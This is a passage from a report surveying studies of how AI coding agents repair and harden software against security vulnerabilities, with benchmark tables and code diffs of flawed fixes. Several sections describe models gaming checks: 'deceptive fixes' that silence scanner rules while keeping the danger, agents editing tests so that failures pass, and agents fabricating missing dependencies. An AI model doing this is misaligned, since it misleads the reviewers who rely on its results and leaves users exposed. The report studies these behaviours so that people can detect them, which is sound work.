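The researchers also examined by hand the repairs for which Terraform could produce a plan, a preview of the changes it would make. In 10 of 14 real-world cases, Gemini's repair removed the warning but not the danger. Nine of those ten repairs rearranged a permission so that the wildcard was no longer where the rule looked for it. GPT-4o made similar repairs in 9 of 14 cases and Claude in 8 of 14. The researchers call these "deceptive fixes", but the term describes the effect of the edits, since the study did not measure intent.

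The rate of 10 in 14 should be read with caution. The sample is small, and most of the real projects dropped out because Terraform could not find components they depended on. When the researchers worked around the missing components, they could judge 31 more of Gemini's repairs, and none was deceptive. That brings the rate to 10 of 45, or 22%, and nearly all of the ten deceptive repairs involve a single rule. All three models are also old now. The study shows that the shortcut occurs across models, but its rate probably depends heavily on which rule the model has to satisfy.

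*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested newer models on 50 Terraform and 20 Kubernetes files, each of which broke a different Checkov rule. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick tried to repair each file under three prompting methods, for a total of 630 runs. A repair counted as successful only if the file still parsed, the targeted rule no longer fired, and no other rule started firing. Every repaired file parsed, but only 32% to 50% of repairs met all three conditions when the model had a single attempt. When a script returned the failures to the model and allowed two more attempts, the rate rose to between 68% and 92%.

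One failure looks like a security improvement. The rule required encryption on a server's disks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this change:

```diff
-  associate_public_ip_address = true
+  associate_public_ip_address = false
```

Removing a public address makes a server harder to reach but leaves the disks unencrypted. A reviewer can catch this by noticing that the changed setting isn't the one the finding is about. After feedback, the model added the encryption.

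Some of the single-attempt failures can be explained by a prompt that asked the model to fix the misconfiguration without naming the rule. But a more detailed prompt, which named the rule and the affected lines, gave worse results on Terraform.

A bigger limit is that Chauhan used Checkov both to find the problems and to check the repairs. The wildcard trick could therefore count as a verified fix. So could deleting the flagged resource, because Chauhan measured the size of each edit but did not reject any edits for being too large. The test also compares only the names of the rules that fire, so it misses a new violation if the file already broke the same rule. Some of the repairs in the 68% to 92% may not protect anything. For permissions, Alsaid and colleagues recommend a stronger check that runs a policy simulator on the file before and after the repair and compares what each version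 allows.

### Checks that run and still let the attack through

A repair can add a real check and put it in the wrong place:

```diff
     os.remove(path)
+    if not is_inside(path, UPLOADS):
+        raise PermissionError(path)
```

An attacker who asks the program to delete a file outside the uploads folder gets an error, but only after the program has deleted the file. A negative test that looks only for the error can miss this, so it should also confirm that the file still exists. The late counts in the Linux bounds annotations came from a similar ordering mistake. To find such errors, a reviewer has to locate the first use of the value and see whether the check comes before it. The diff may not show that line, because diffs usually include only a few unchanged lines around each edit.

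Another repair blocks the attack that somebody reported and leaves close relatives open. In this example, an attacker has read the system's password file by sending the name `../../etc/passwd`, in which each `../` moves up one folder:

```diff
+    if "../" in name:
+        abort(400)
     return send_file(os.path.join(UPLOADS, name))
```

The original exploit now fails. But `os.path.join` discards the uploads folder if the name begins with a slash, so an attacker can send `/etc/passwd` instead. A sound fix would resolve the full path and check that it is inside the folder. A sign of the faulty kind of fix is a condition built from text in the bug report. The length check in Bai and colleagues' example had the same weakness, since shorter attacks still got through. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on judging the work of coding agents, lists a related behaviour called visible-test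 overfitting, in which an agent writes code that fits the sample inputs or expected strings in the tests it can see.

Error handling can cancel a check that is otherwise correct:

```diff
-    verify_signature(package)
+    try:
+        verify_signature(package)
+    except SignatureError:
+        pass
     install(package)
```

If an edit makes a program ignore errors from its signature check, the program still verifies the signature but installs the package whatever the result. Such an edit might begin as an honest attempt to fix a crash on an unsigned test package. Any new handler that does nothing, or that logs the error and carries on, needs a reason why carrying on is safe. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that replaced specific error handling with an empty handler after a user asked it to "optimize performance", and no scanner rule matched the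 change.

### Tests that change to suit the code

An agent can also make a failing test pass by editing the test:

```diff
-    assert client.get("/admin").status_code == 403
+    assert client.get("/admin").status_code in (200, 403)
```

Code 403 means the server refused the request, and 200 means it succeeded. The old line was a negative test, but the new one passes whether or not a stranger can open the administrator's page. *The Verification Horizon* lists other forms of the same behaviour: adding a marker that skips a test or expects it to fail, updating a stored snapshot, and changing the expected output. Any of these in the same diff as a security change is a reason to review the diff closely.

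Tests sometimes have to change. If a hardening change makes the server return 404 instead of 403, an assertion that expects 403 is out of date. The paper similarly cautions that some edits to which tests run only skip tests that can't work on a particular platform. A reviewer can tell most legitimate edits from weakened checks by running the old tests against the new code and asking for an explanation of each failure.

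*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes two experiments built to catch agents taking such shortcuts. ImpossibleBench gives an agent tests that contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them only by violating the specification. EvilGenie uses hidden tests, checks the test files for edits and inspects the code.

In the paper's own experiments, agents had to set up software projects with missing dependencies, and some fabricated the missing parts to finish. Telling them not to reduced the fabrication but did not stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small, and the tasks did not concern security. But the same shortcut would be serious if the missing part were a library that verifies signatures, because the easiest substitute to write is a function that approves every signature.

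Telling the agent not to change the tests may therefore help, but a restriction it can't override is better. That could mean keeping the tests where the agent can't write to them, or restoring the original test files before the final run.

### Protections lost over repeated edits

A model can remove protections over a series of requests, even when no single request mentions them. Chen and colleagues gave models 24 small Python and Java programs, each with a working defence and a set of tests, and asked for ten rounds of changes. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the resulting sequences ended with more scanner findings than they started with. That share was highest for requests for new features (52.8%) and lowest for requests for better security (28.6%). These percentages are approximate at best, because each kind of request had only 24 sequences and the reported figures don't correspond to whole numbers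 of sequences.

These figures count findings of every severity. When the researchers counted only critical and high-severity findings, using three other models, between 4.2% and 10.5% of chains got worse.

One safeguard is to reject any edit that adds a scanner finding. The researchers tested this and several alternatives with GPT-5-Nano. Claude Opus 4.5 then reviewed the code from before and after the ten rounds for security problems that the scanner misses, such as deleted defences.

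| Safeguard | Chains with more serious scanner findings | Chains with more problems found by the reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security guidance in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner must report nothing new | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and scanner together | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system with protected code | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner rule worked as designed, since no chain ended with more serious findings. But hidden problems were no rarer than with no safeguard. The paper claims that the rule made them more common, perhaps because the model makes larger rewrites when the scanner raises no warnings. The evidence for this is weak. The percentages match 12 of 96 chains without a safeguard and 20 of 96 with the rule, a difference that chance could easily produce. The models also changed about 72,000 lines without a safeguard and 71,000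 with the rule, which doesn't fit the explanation that the rule led to larger rewrites.

The full system's result is more convincing, as 2 chains in 96 is far fewer than 12. Before each edit, the system lists the code that appears to protect something, such as functions whose names begin with `validate_` and functions that stand between a user's input and a dangerous operation. It then rejects edits that remove anything important on the list. In one example, a model asked to "simplify the code" deleted `validate_user_input`. The database queries still kept commands separate from data, so the scanner correctly found no new injection flaw, but the program had lost a second layer of defence. In a worse case, a request for an administrator shortcut led to a route that skipped the permission check. With this protection, the system completed only 77% of the tasks.

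The removed lines in a diff therefore matter as much to a reviewer as the added ones, particularly where a function that validates, cleans or authorises something has disappeared. Limiting the number of AI revision rounds may also help. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that 27% of rounds with security-focused prompts brought a net improvement, and most of those were among the first three rounds. Subtler flaws in later rounds often offset those gains, so the code tended to be less secure after ten rounds.

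### New weaknesses in the repaired code

A repair can also remove a weakness and add a different one. A common example is a pattern that validates a username:

```diff
+    if not re.fullmatch(r"([A-Za-z0-9]+)*", username):
+        abort(400)
```

The pattern accepts only letters and digits, as the developer wanted. But it contains one repetition inside another, so there are many ways to divide a name into groups. If an attacker sends 30 letters followed by an exclamation mark, the program may try more than 500 million divisions before it rejects the name. A few such requests could keep a server too busy to respond to other users. The simpler pattern `[A-Za-z0-9]*` accepts the same names without this problem.

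Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) found in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* that all five models they tested sometimes introduced inefficient patterns like this one. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Each completed ten partly written programs in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, with ten samples per task. The researchers then tried four ways of getting more secure code and looked for weaknesses with CodeQL, custom scripts and a manual check. The study is large, with about 9,600 samples, but the tasks are short snippets.

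The table gives the average across models. The percentages refer to combinations of a programming task and a language, 40 for each model.

| Strategy | Removed every original weakness and added none | Added at least one new type of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model its insecure code as an example to avoid | 11.5% | 19.5% |
| Give a list of security practices to follow | 18.8% | 23.4% |
| Have the model write its own security prompt first | 24.6% | 20.2% |
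| Fine-tune the model on secure code | 35.0% | 10.6% |

With two of the three prompting strategies, new weaknesses were more common than clean repairs. But many of the new weaknesses were less serious than the old ones. For example, an error message that reveals internal details has a severity of 5.4 out of 10, compared with 9.8 for a flaw that lets attackers run commands. When the models wrote their own prompts, total severity fell by between 53% and 69%, depending on the model. The code usually became safer overall, even though counting weaknesses sometimes suggested otherwise.

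The table may overstate how often a repair causes a new weakness. The models generated fresh samples for each strategy, and even samples from the same prompt differ. Without a second set of ordinary samples for comparison, some of the "new" weaknesses could be normal variation. Fine-tuning's lead over the prompts may not carry over to other code, because its training data contained secure answers to the same ten tasks.

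Even so, it helps to scan the whole changed file and compare the full list of findings with the earlier one. Newly added validation code deserves the most attention, because four of the five models introduced improper input validation more often than any other weakness.

### An inverted check in Linux

In February 2026, a hardening check written by a person reached the main Linux source tree with its meaning reversed. It was part of a set of new memory allocation functions by Kees Cook. Biggers (2026), in *[PATCH 6.12 2/7] slab*, a later copy of the work for an older kernel, explains that the functions set an array's `counted_by` field automatically, which prevents the late counts that caused so many false alarms. The functions also had to catch requests too large for the field. If a field can hold numbers only up to 255, a program that asks for 300 elements would store 44, and the bounds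 check would then block legitimate accesses.

A macro, a named piece of code that the compiler inserts wherever the name appears, tested for this. Here it is in shortened form, with the later correction:

```diff
-#define overflows_flex_counter_type(...)  (!overflows_type(...))
+#define overflows_flex_counter_type(...)  (overflows_type(...))
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Going by its name, the macro should be true when the number is too large, but it was true when the number fitted. The allocator was written to match the name, so it refused memory whenever the macro was true.

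| Request, for a field that holds up to 255 | Intended result | Result with the inverted test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 elements | Allocate | Refuse |
| 300 elements | Refuse | Allocate |

Before version 22, Clang gave the macro no information about the field, so the macro treated any number as one that would fit. Eric Biggers replied to Cook that the functions appeared to reject every request unless the kernel was built with a pre-release of Clang 22. His own kernel, built with Clang 21.1.8, would not start.

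Cook explained that the macro was documented as true when the number *can* be represented, and the code matched the documentation. He had renamed the macro "in a confusing way" and then used it wrongly himself. To see the reversal, a reader had to compare the macro's name and comment with the place where the allocator used the result.

The tests had little chance of catching the inverted condition, because it compiles as easily as a correct one. Torvalds's *Merge tag 'kmalloc_obj-treewide-v7.0-rc1'* reproduces Cook's message, which lists successful builds for 18 processor types but no test of a running kernel. Cook said he had booted kernels with the change earlier, but in the final weeks had mostly just checked that the code compiled.

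The size of the change also made review difficult. A script had converted existing code to the new functions, and an earlier version of the conversion, in *[PATCH v5 2/4] slab*, touched 7,863 files. Cook wrote that he never emailed the conversion because it was so large, although he published copies for an automated build service. The new functions were in linux-next, the tree where developers test upcoming changes together, for the whole development cycle, but apparently without the conversions.

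Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, noticed the fault partly by luck, because Clang turned the reversed logic into such strange machine code that another build tool printed warnings. He told Cook that the error was in the source code, not the compiler, and published a fix the same afternoon. In *slab.h*, he removed the exclamation mark and also took the check out of the allocator, because he did not want that kind of code in a basic function. He left the comment above the macro unchanged, so it still described the old meaning.

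Coccinelle, a tool that applies fixed rules, converted the code, and Cook blamed his own renaming for the error. People make this mistake without a language model too. As with the Linux annotations, the inverted check was noticed because it was too strict. Testing one request for 255 elements and one for 256 would have caught either an inverted or a missing check, provided the compiler could read the field's size.

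## How often AI security fixes fail when they are tested against attacks

Most published studies measure repairs of known vulnerabilities, not preventive hardening, so their failure rates don't transfer directly to sandbox policies or bounds annotations. A repair often requires finding the cause of a complicated bug, which a hardening change may not. But an agent repairing a bug can see when its edit did nothing, because the attack still works, so these studies can't show how often hardening has no effect.

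Preventive changes can also pass a check without providing protection, because the same models make them in the same kind of loop. The closest equivalent test for preventive changes is by Zhou and colleagues, who used a solver to check access policies and found that about a third of first drafts passed every check.

### Six complex vulnerabilities

The most widely reported figures come from 1Password, which sells a password manager. In August 2026 its new research group tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, covers six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, found in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging system Apache ActiveMQ, the Java library Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. All six became public between March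 26 and May 12, 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. The researchers chose only vulnerabilities whose official fix involved several files, functions or code paths.

Each model tried to repair each vulnerability 540 times, 20 times for each combination of three ways of working and nine prompts. The model either wrote the patch in one pass, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored the code freely. The prompts differed in how much information they gave the model and whether that information was correct. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 resulting patches because the model had tried to look up the official fix.

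The models also did most of the grading. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two results. They used the official fix as the standard for a complete and correct repair. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the full breakdown for the remaining 6,080 patches:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
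|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left a way to exploit it | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but added a new security issue | 2.3% |
| Left a way to exploit it and added a new security issue | 2.2% |

Incomplete repairs were far more common than new vulnerabilities. The patches in the second row can also do more harm than the row's label suggests. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that some of them rejected valid input, while others replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones, so the code no longer refused input by default.

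More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also *fragile*, meaning that they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluates text as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input, which stopped the example attack. A sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one, so that it wouldn't matter which characters an attacker sent. If the clean fixes were fragile as often as the two groups combined, only about 17% of all patches would be both clean and robust. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes a similar figure from one of the researchers.

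### The effect of right and wrong guidance

When the prompt contained carefully checked information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, 31% of patches were clean. When that information was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix, 15% were. Yamashita (2026), in a Japanese-language article for ITmedia, reports from the revised paper that 24.7% of patches were clean with no guidance about the fix, and 7.4% were clean with a plausible but wrong fix in the prompt.

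Good advice raised the rate by about six percentage points, while a convincing wrong suggestion lowered it by about 17. In some runs the model found information that contradicted the prompt but followed the prompt anyway. Hardening requests often come with a proposed solution, such as a scanner's suggested setting or a reviewer's guess about which field holds a buffer's size. If the proposal is wrong, a model that accepts it may carefully make the wrong change.

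Success also varied widely between the six vulnerabilities. The study includes thousands of patches, but each vulnerability makes up roughly a sixth of the average. Replacing one that the models always failed to fix with one they always fixed would raise the average by about 17 percentage points. More attempts at the same six would make their averages more precise, but wouldn't show how the models do on other vulnerabilities.

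### Disputes over the 26%

The grading is the study's weakest part. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, collects problems that the researchers had reported in their own paper. The automated grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability Copy Fail, 248 of 783 patches contained the same off-by-one error as the official fix used as the answer key. The kernel developers corrected the error one commit later. The graders caught it in only 24 of the 248 patches.

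Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a security issue from 4.5% to roughly 8%. In Chrome, about 40% of the patches that used the right overall design moved the bug into another function instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of them as clean. Both errors make the models look better than they were, though "disinformation" is a strong word for flaws that the researchers documented themselves.

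Other features of the study make the models look worse. The security firm Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in a project to patch open-source software, published a critical review of the study in September 2026. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's OpenSSF guide, summarises the review. Some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. After leaving out patches that appeared to use the official fix, Trail of Bits calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the supplied exploit.

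The 86% and 26% figures are compatible because the first is the share of patches that stop a known attack, while the second is the share that close every known attack route and preserve the program's proper behaviour. Trail of Bits itself said that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

1Password and Trail of Bits both have an interest in the answer. 1Password is a security vendor that was launching a research group, and its paper criticises two patches from the OpenAI project. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes that project as a partnership that produced 64 pull requests across 19 projects in its first week. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, also objects in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) that the 1Password paper ignored closely related research and called comments from three people in the industry "peer review".

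1Password has since acknowledged that its settings may have limited what the tools could do. It says it chose those settings to imitate the constraints developers work under, including mistaken advice. An October revision kept the 26% figure but narrowed the paper's title to complex and novel vulnerabilities.

The study also didn't compare the AI patches with developers' patches, so it can't show whether developers would have done better under the same conditions. Experts get these repairs wrong too, as the error in the first Linux fix shows. The 26% is best treated as a rough result for hard, multi-part bugs, obtained with default settings and sometimes misleading instructions. It is not a failure rate for AI patches in general, and it doesn't show whether unreviewed patches do more harm than good.

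### Stopping the crash and fixing the bug

An earlier benchmark, Meta's AutoPatchBench, avoided some of these problems by using tests instead of model graders. It was released in April 2025 and contains 136 vulnerabilities found by fuzzing C and C++ programs. Meta's engineers tried several models on 113 of the simpler cases, using a basic program that let a model rewrite one function. The program built each patch, ran the input that had caused the crash, and returned any errors so that the model could try again.

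The models produced a patch that built and stopped the crash for about 60% of the bugs. The engineers then ran two tests that the models had not been given. They fuzzed each patched program for another ten minutes and compared its internal values with those of the developers' fixed version. Only 5% to 11% of the bugs had a patch that passed both tests.

Llama 4 Maverick's patches stopped the crash in 73 of the 113 cases. Security experts examined 44 of those patches, all of which had survived the extra fuzzing, and accepted five. All five had also passed the comparison of internal values, but so had seven that the experts rejected.

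The low final rate reflects old models and a tool that could edit only one function, so it doesn't show how well current systems perform. Meta's engineers also presented the results as a baseline, not a rigorous comparison of models. The more lasting result is that many times more patches passed the loop's own check than passed expert review. More retries kept increasing the number of patches that stopped the crash, but this alone doesn't show that correct patches became more common.

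### New vulnerabilities in ordinary bug fixes

An edit can also introduce a new vulnerability. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, measured this risk with SWE-bench, a collection of problems reported in Python projects on GitHub, with the developers' solutions. Most of the problems are unrelated to security. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 more than 20,000 of them, along with the files that the developers had changed.

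The model's patches introduced 185 new vulnerabilities, about nine times as many as the 20 in the developers' patches. That is still fewer than one for every 100 patches. The researchers counted a vulnerability only if at least two of three scanners reported it in the same file. This reduces false alarms but misses vulnerabilities that only one scanner recognises, so both totals are probably too low. The scanners did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

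Three agent systems also added vulnerabilities on a smaller set of about 2,300 problems, and the one that gave the model the most freedom added the most. Vulnerabilities were more common in patches that touched more files or contained more new code. They also tended to appear when the problem report lacked a code example, a description of the expected behaviour and steps to reproduce the fault. These are correlations, and harder problems may produce both longer patches and vaguer reports. Vague requests and large edits are still reasonable warning signs in hardening changes too.

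The models in the earlier study are several generations old. 1Password's study doesn't directly update its results, because it tested newer models on repairing serious vulnerabilities and used models instead of scanners to look for new flaws. Neither study gives a reliable current rate at which AI adds security flaws during ordinary work.

### Developers' tests as a stricter standard

When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test of how the program should behave afterwards, which checks more than whether the crash has stopped. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects and ran these tests on patches from three AI repair systems. Of the patches that stopped the original exploit and passed the project's existing tests, more than 40% failed the developers' new tests.

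One example is a crash in the programming language PHP, in the function `range()`, which lists the values between two limits. When given certain combinations of a number and a piece of text, the function treated both as text and then read memory incorrectly. The developers fixed this by sending mixed inputs to the part of the function that handles numbers, so `range(9.9, '0')` counts down from 9.9 to 0.9. An AI-generated patch instead raised an error unless both inputs were text. It stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, but it made the function reject calls that PHP is meant to support.

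That patch was too strict rather than too weak, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of the patches left programs open to attack. A developer's test can also reject a reasonable alternative design. Passing one is better evidence, though not conclusive. The researchers found that more than 70% of the patches that passed were equivalent to the developers' own, and that the others had shortcomings such as unnecessary complexity.

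Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used the same kind of test to follow progress between models. Two of the three also worked on the earlier study, so the results are not fully independent. They gave three generations of Claude the same 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects, with the same agent software:

| Model | Stopped the original exploit | Passed existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
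|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The project's existing tests missed most bad patches. They rejected about 5% of Opus 4.7's patches, while the developers' new tests rejected 39%. Models are improving on the new tests, but about a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit still failed them.

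The researchers also showed how much success rates depend on the information the model is given. When they told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects, the share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 72% to 92%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. When they showed the model a readable exploit for the Go projects, the share that stopped the exploit rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, and the share that passed the developers' tests rose from 41.9% to 48.4%. The extra information mostly helped the model pass the check it could anticipate. These are single runs on small groups of bugs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

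Some test setups let agents find an existing fix. In one run with web access, an agent went straight to the official fix online and followed it. In another, it found a nearly identical earlier fix in the project's version history. Setup errors can also cause a correct fix to be recorded as a failure. One agent fixed the flaw correctly but also updated a test file, which prevented the evaluation software from adding the developers' test, so the software recorded a failure. Published success rates are hard to interpret without these details.

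### PatchBench and the latest rates

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the strictest large test so far, a benchmark of 213 repair tasks in C and C++ programs. The team built it after finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, could pass 97.3% of an older benchmark that tested patches only against the original exploit. Some of that success may come from memorization, since on average a quarter of the patches from three leading agents closely resembled the developers' published fixes.

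The researchers moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same programs and rewrote the surrounding code, so that remembering the original fixes would be less useful to an agent. They chose bugs whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent couldn't find the right place just by reading the report. They also checked every reference fix by hand, removed unrelated changes, and discarded tasks whose official fix had missed the cause.

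Each patch had to pass security tests and behaviour tests. For the security tests, the researchers used fuzzing to generate other inputs that triggered the same vulnerability, and a patch passed only if none of them caused a memory error. A method that started from the original exploit and varied its path through the program produced a median of 33 such inputs per vulnerability, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing. For the behaviour tests, the researchers ran harmless inputs and the project's unit tests, and the patched program had to produce the same results as the reference version without new memory errors.

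| Agent | Original exploit stopped | Related attacks stopped | Normal behaviour correct | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, about one in six patches that stopped the original exploit still allowed a related attack. Even more patches stopped all the attacks but changed how the program behaved for legitimate users. Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original exploit, but only 45.3% passed all the tests. Testing only the original exploit also gives a misleading ranking of the agents, since GPT-5 did much better than Gemini 3.5 Flash on that test but slightly worse overall.

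The researchers checked whether the stricter test was rejecting good patches that merely behaved differently. They read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of program output, and judged every one to be wrong. They also found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed everything left part of the cause unfixed, which would lower the 59.2% to about 55%.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task didn't help much. The best agent's success rate rose to 61.5% by $15 and then stopped rising. About half of the failed fixes that stopped the original exploit were local checks near the crash, a pattern also seen in weak filters and misplaced checks. All 11 agents failed on 67 of the tasks.

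The way the researchers selected these tasks made them harder than a random sample of bugs, and they cover only C and C++. All the agents used a medium reasoning setting. Agents would probably do better on simple bugs with a local cause, and could do worse on vulnerabilities that span several components, like those in 1Password's study.

As of December 2026, the best published rates for fully correct repairs of difficult vulnerabilities are around 55% to 60%, when the agent has the exploit, a working build and no misleading instructions. Newer models have come out since 1Password, Le and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues ran their tests, so current rates are probably higher. In the same agent software, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of PatchBench and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

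The kind of failure has changed along with the rate. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had the older Gemini 2.0 Flash write 319 patches for vulnerabilities in Java programs, with no special training or examples. Only 24.8% were fully correct, and 51.4% failed both the security tests and the functional tests. A project's own test suite would have caught many of these bad patches. The newest agents in PatchBench almost always stop the reported attack, so the usual acceptance signals miss a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

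### What each study counted as success

The studies used different bugs, models and instructions, so rates should not be compared across rows of the table below. Within most rows, the rate falls as the test gets stricter. The 86% for 1Password's patches comes from the Trail of Bits review and covers only part of the set. Meta's 39% is based on the assumption that the 44 patches the experts examined were all the patches that survived fuzzing. Yu and colleagues started with patches that had already passed the basic tests, so their first figure is 100% by definition.

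| Study and system | Loosest test | Stricter test | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajadi and colleagues, Llama 3.3 | No new vulnerability that two scanners agree on: about 99% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Crash stops: 65% | Survives more fuzzing: 39% | Experts accept the patch: 4% |
| Al-Maamari, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not compared here | Not compared here | Compiles, and passes security and functional tests: 25% |
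| Yu and colleagues, three repair systems | Exploit stops and existing tests pass: 100% | Not measured | Developers' new tests pass: under 60% |
| 1Password, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Supplied exploit stops: 86% | All known routes closed, no new security issue: 46% | Behaviour also unchanged: 26% |
| Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | Exploit stops: 90% | Not compared here | Developers' new tests pass: 61% |
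| Shen and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Exploit stops: 97% | Related attacks also stop: 82% | Normal behaviour also correct: 59% |

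## Why reviewers approve bad hardening changes

Mistakes that pass the usual tests reach a human reviewer, who typically sees a short diff, a clear explanation and a list of passing tests. The reviewer's natural response is to approve the change, and that is usually the right decision.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The term comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits, which distinguished between following a machine's wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A reviewer can make both mistakes on one change, by accepting an agent's wrong claim about which field holds a buffer's size and then looking no further because the scanner reports no problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias among the open problems of AI-assisted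 review.

### Why hardening is easy to approve

Hardening changes tend to be small and similar. A project that adopts bounds annotations may receive dozens of one-line edits that differ only in their field names, and after twenty good ones a reviewer has little reason to study the next. A bad edit can also look correct, as the line that broke bcachefs did.

A hardening change can replace a better count with a wrong one, and a protection that does nothing can persuade people to skip other precautions. Such changes can still seem low-risk, partly because the label "hardening" suggests that the worst outcome is no effect. A long, fluent explanation adds to this impression because it reads as if somebody has already checked the details, but the explanations that came with one libwebp commit and with the XFS patch both contained errors.

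Reviewers probably approve bad hardening changes mainly because a missing protection has no visible symptom. A program with a sandbox that blocks nothing still works, so approving the sandbox looks like a good decision until an attack succeeds. Users do complain about broken features, so reviewers learn from experience to look for breakage.

### A model of what gets through

Some arithmetic shows how this interacts with the number of changes. Let N be the number of hardening changes, d the share that are defective, t the share of defects that tests catch, and r the share of the remaining defects that the reviewer finds. Then:

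defective changes merged = N × d × (1 − t) × (1 − r)

The numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow:

| Situation | Changes | Defective | Left after tests | Reviewer finds | Defective changes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Twice the changes, same attention | 400 | 40 | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| Twice the changes, less attention | 400 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 12 |
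| As above, but tests catch none of the defects | 400 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 24 |

Doubling the volume doubles the number of bad merges, and the drop in attention doubles it again. The last row applies when every defect makes the protection too weak or inert, because ordinary tests pass either way.

At the starting point, 190 changes reach the reviewer and only 10 of them are bad. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right about 95% of the time and would hear of few mistakes, so approving without reading could easily become a habit.

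Researchers have measured some of these inputs better than others:

- **Volume (N).** At least one company has recorded a doubling in detail, as described below.
- **Defect rate (d).** There is no figure for hardening as a whole. Zhou and colleagues' failure rate of about two thirds for access policies came from deliberately tricky scenarios, and routine annotations may do much better than the assumed 10%.
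- **Tests (t).** Half is probably generous. In the study of repairs by Le and colleagues, existing tests rejected fewer than one of Claude Opus 4.7's patches for every seven that the developers' new tests rejected.
- **Reviewers (r).** Both 70% and 40% are guesses. The closest measurement comes from an experiment in which unaided reviewers found a median of 50% of planted problems, most of them unrelated to security.

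The drop from 70% to 40% is the weakest assumption, because studies of busy reviewers have measured how much they write, not how many defects they find.

### Review at twice the volume

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can comment on before it joins the main code.) The company met the goal in ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

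| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

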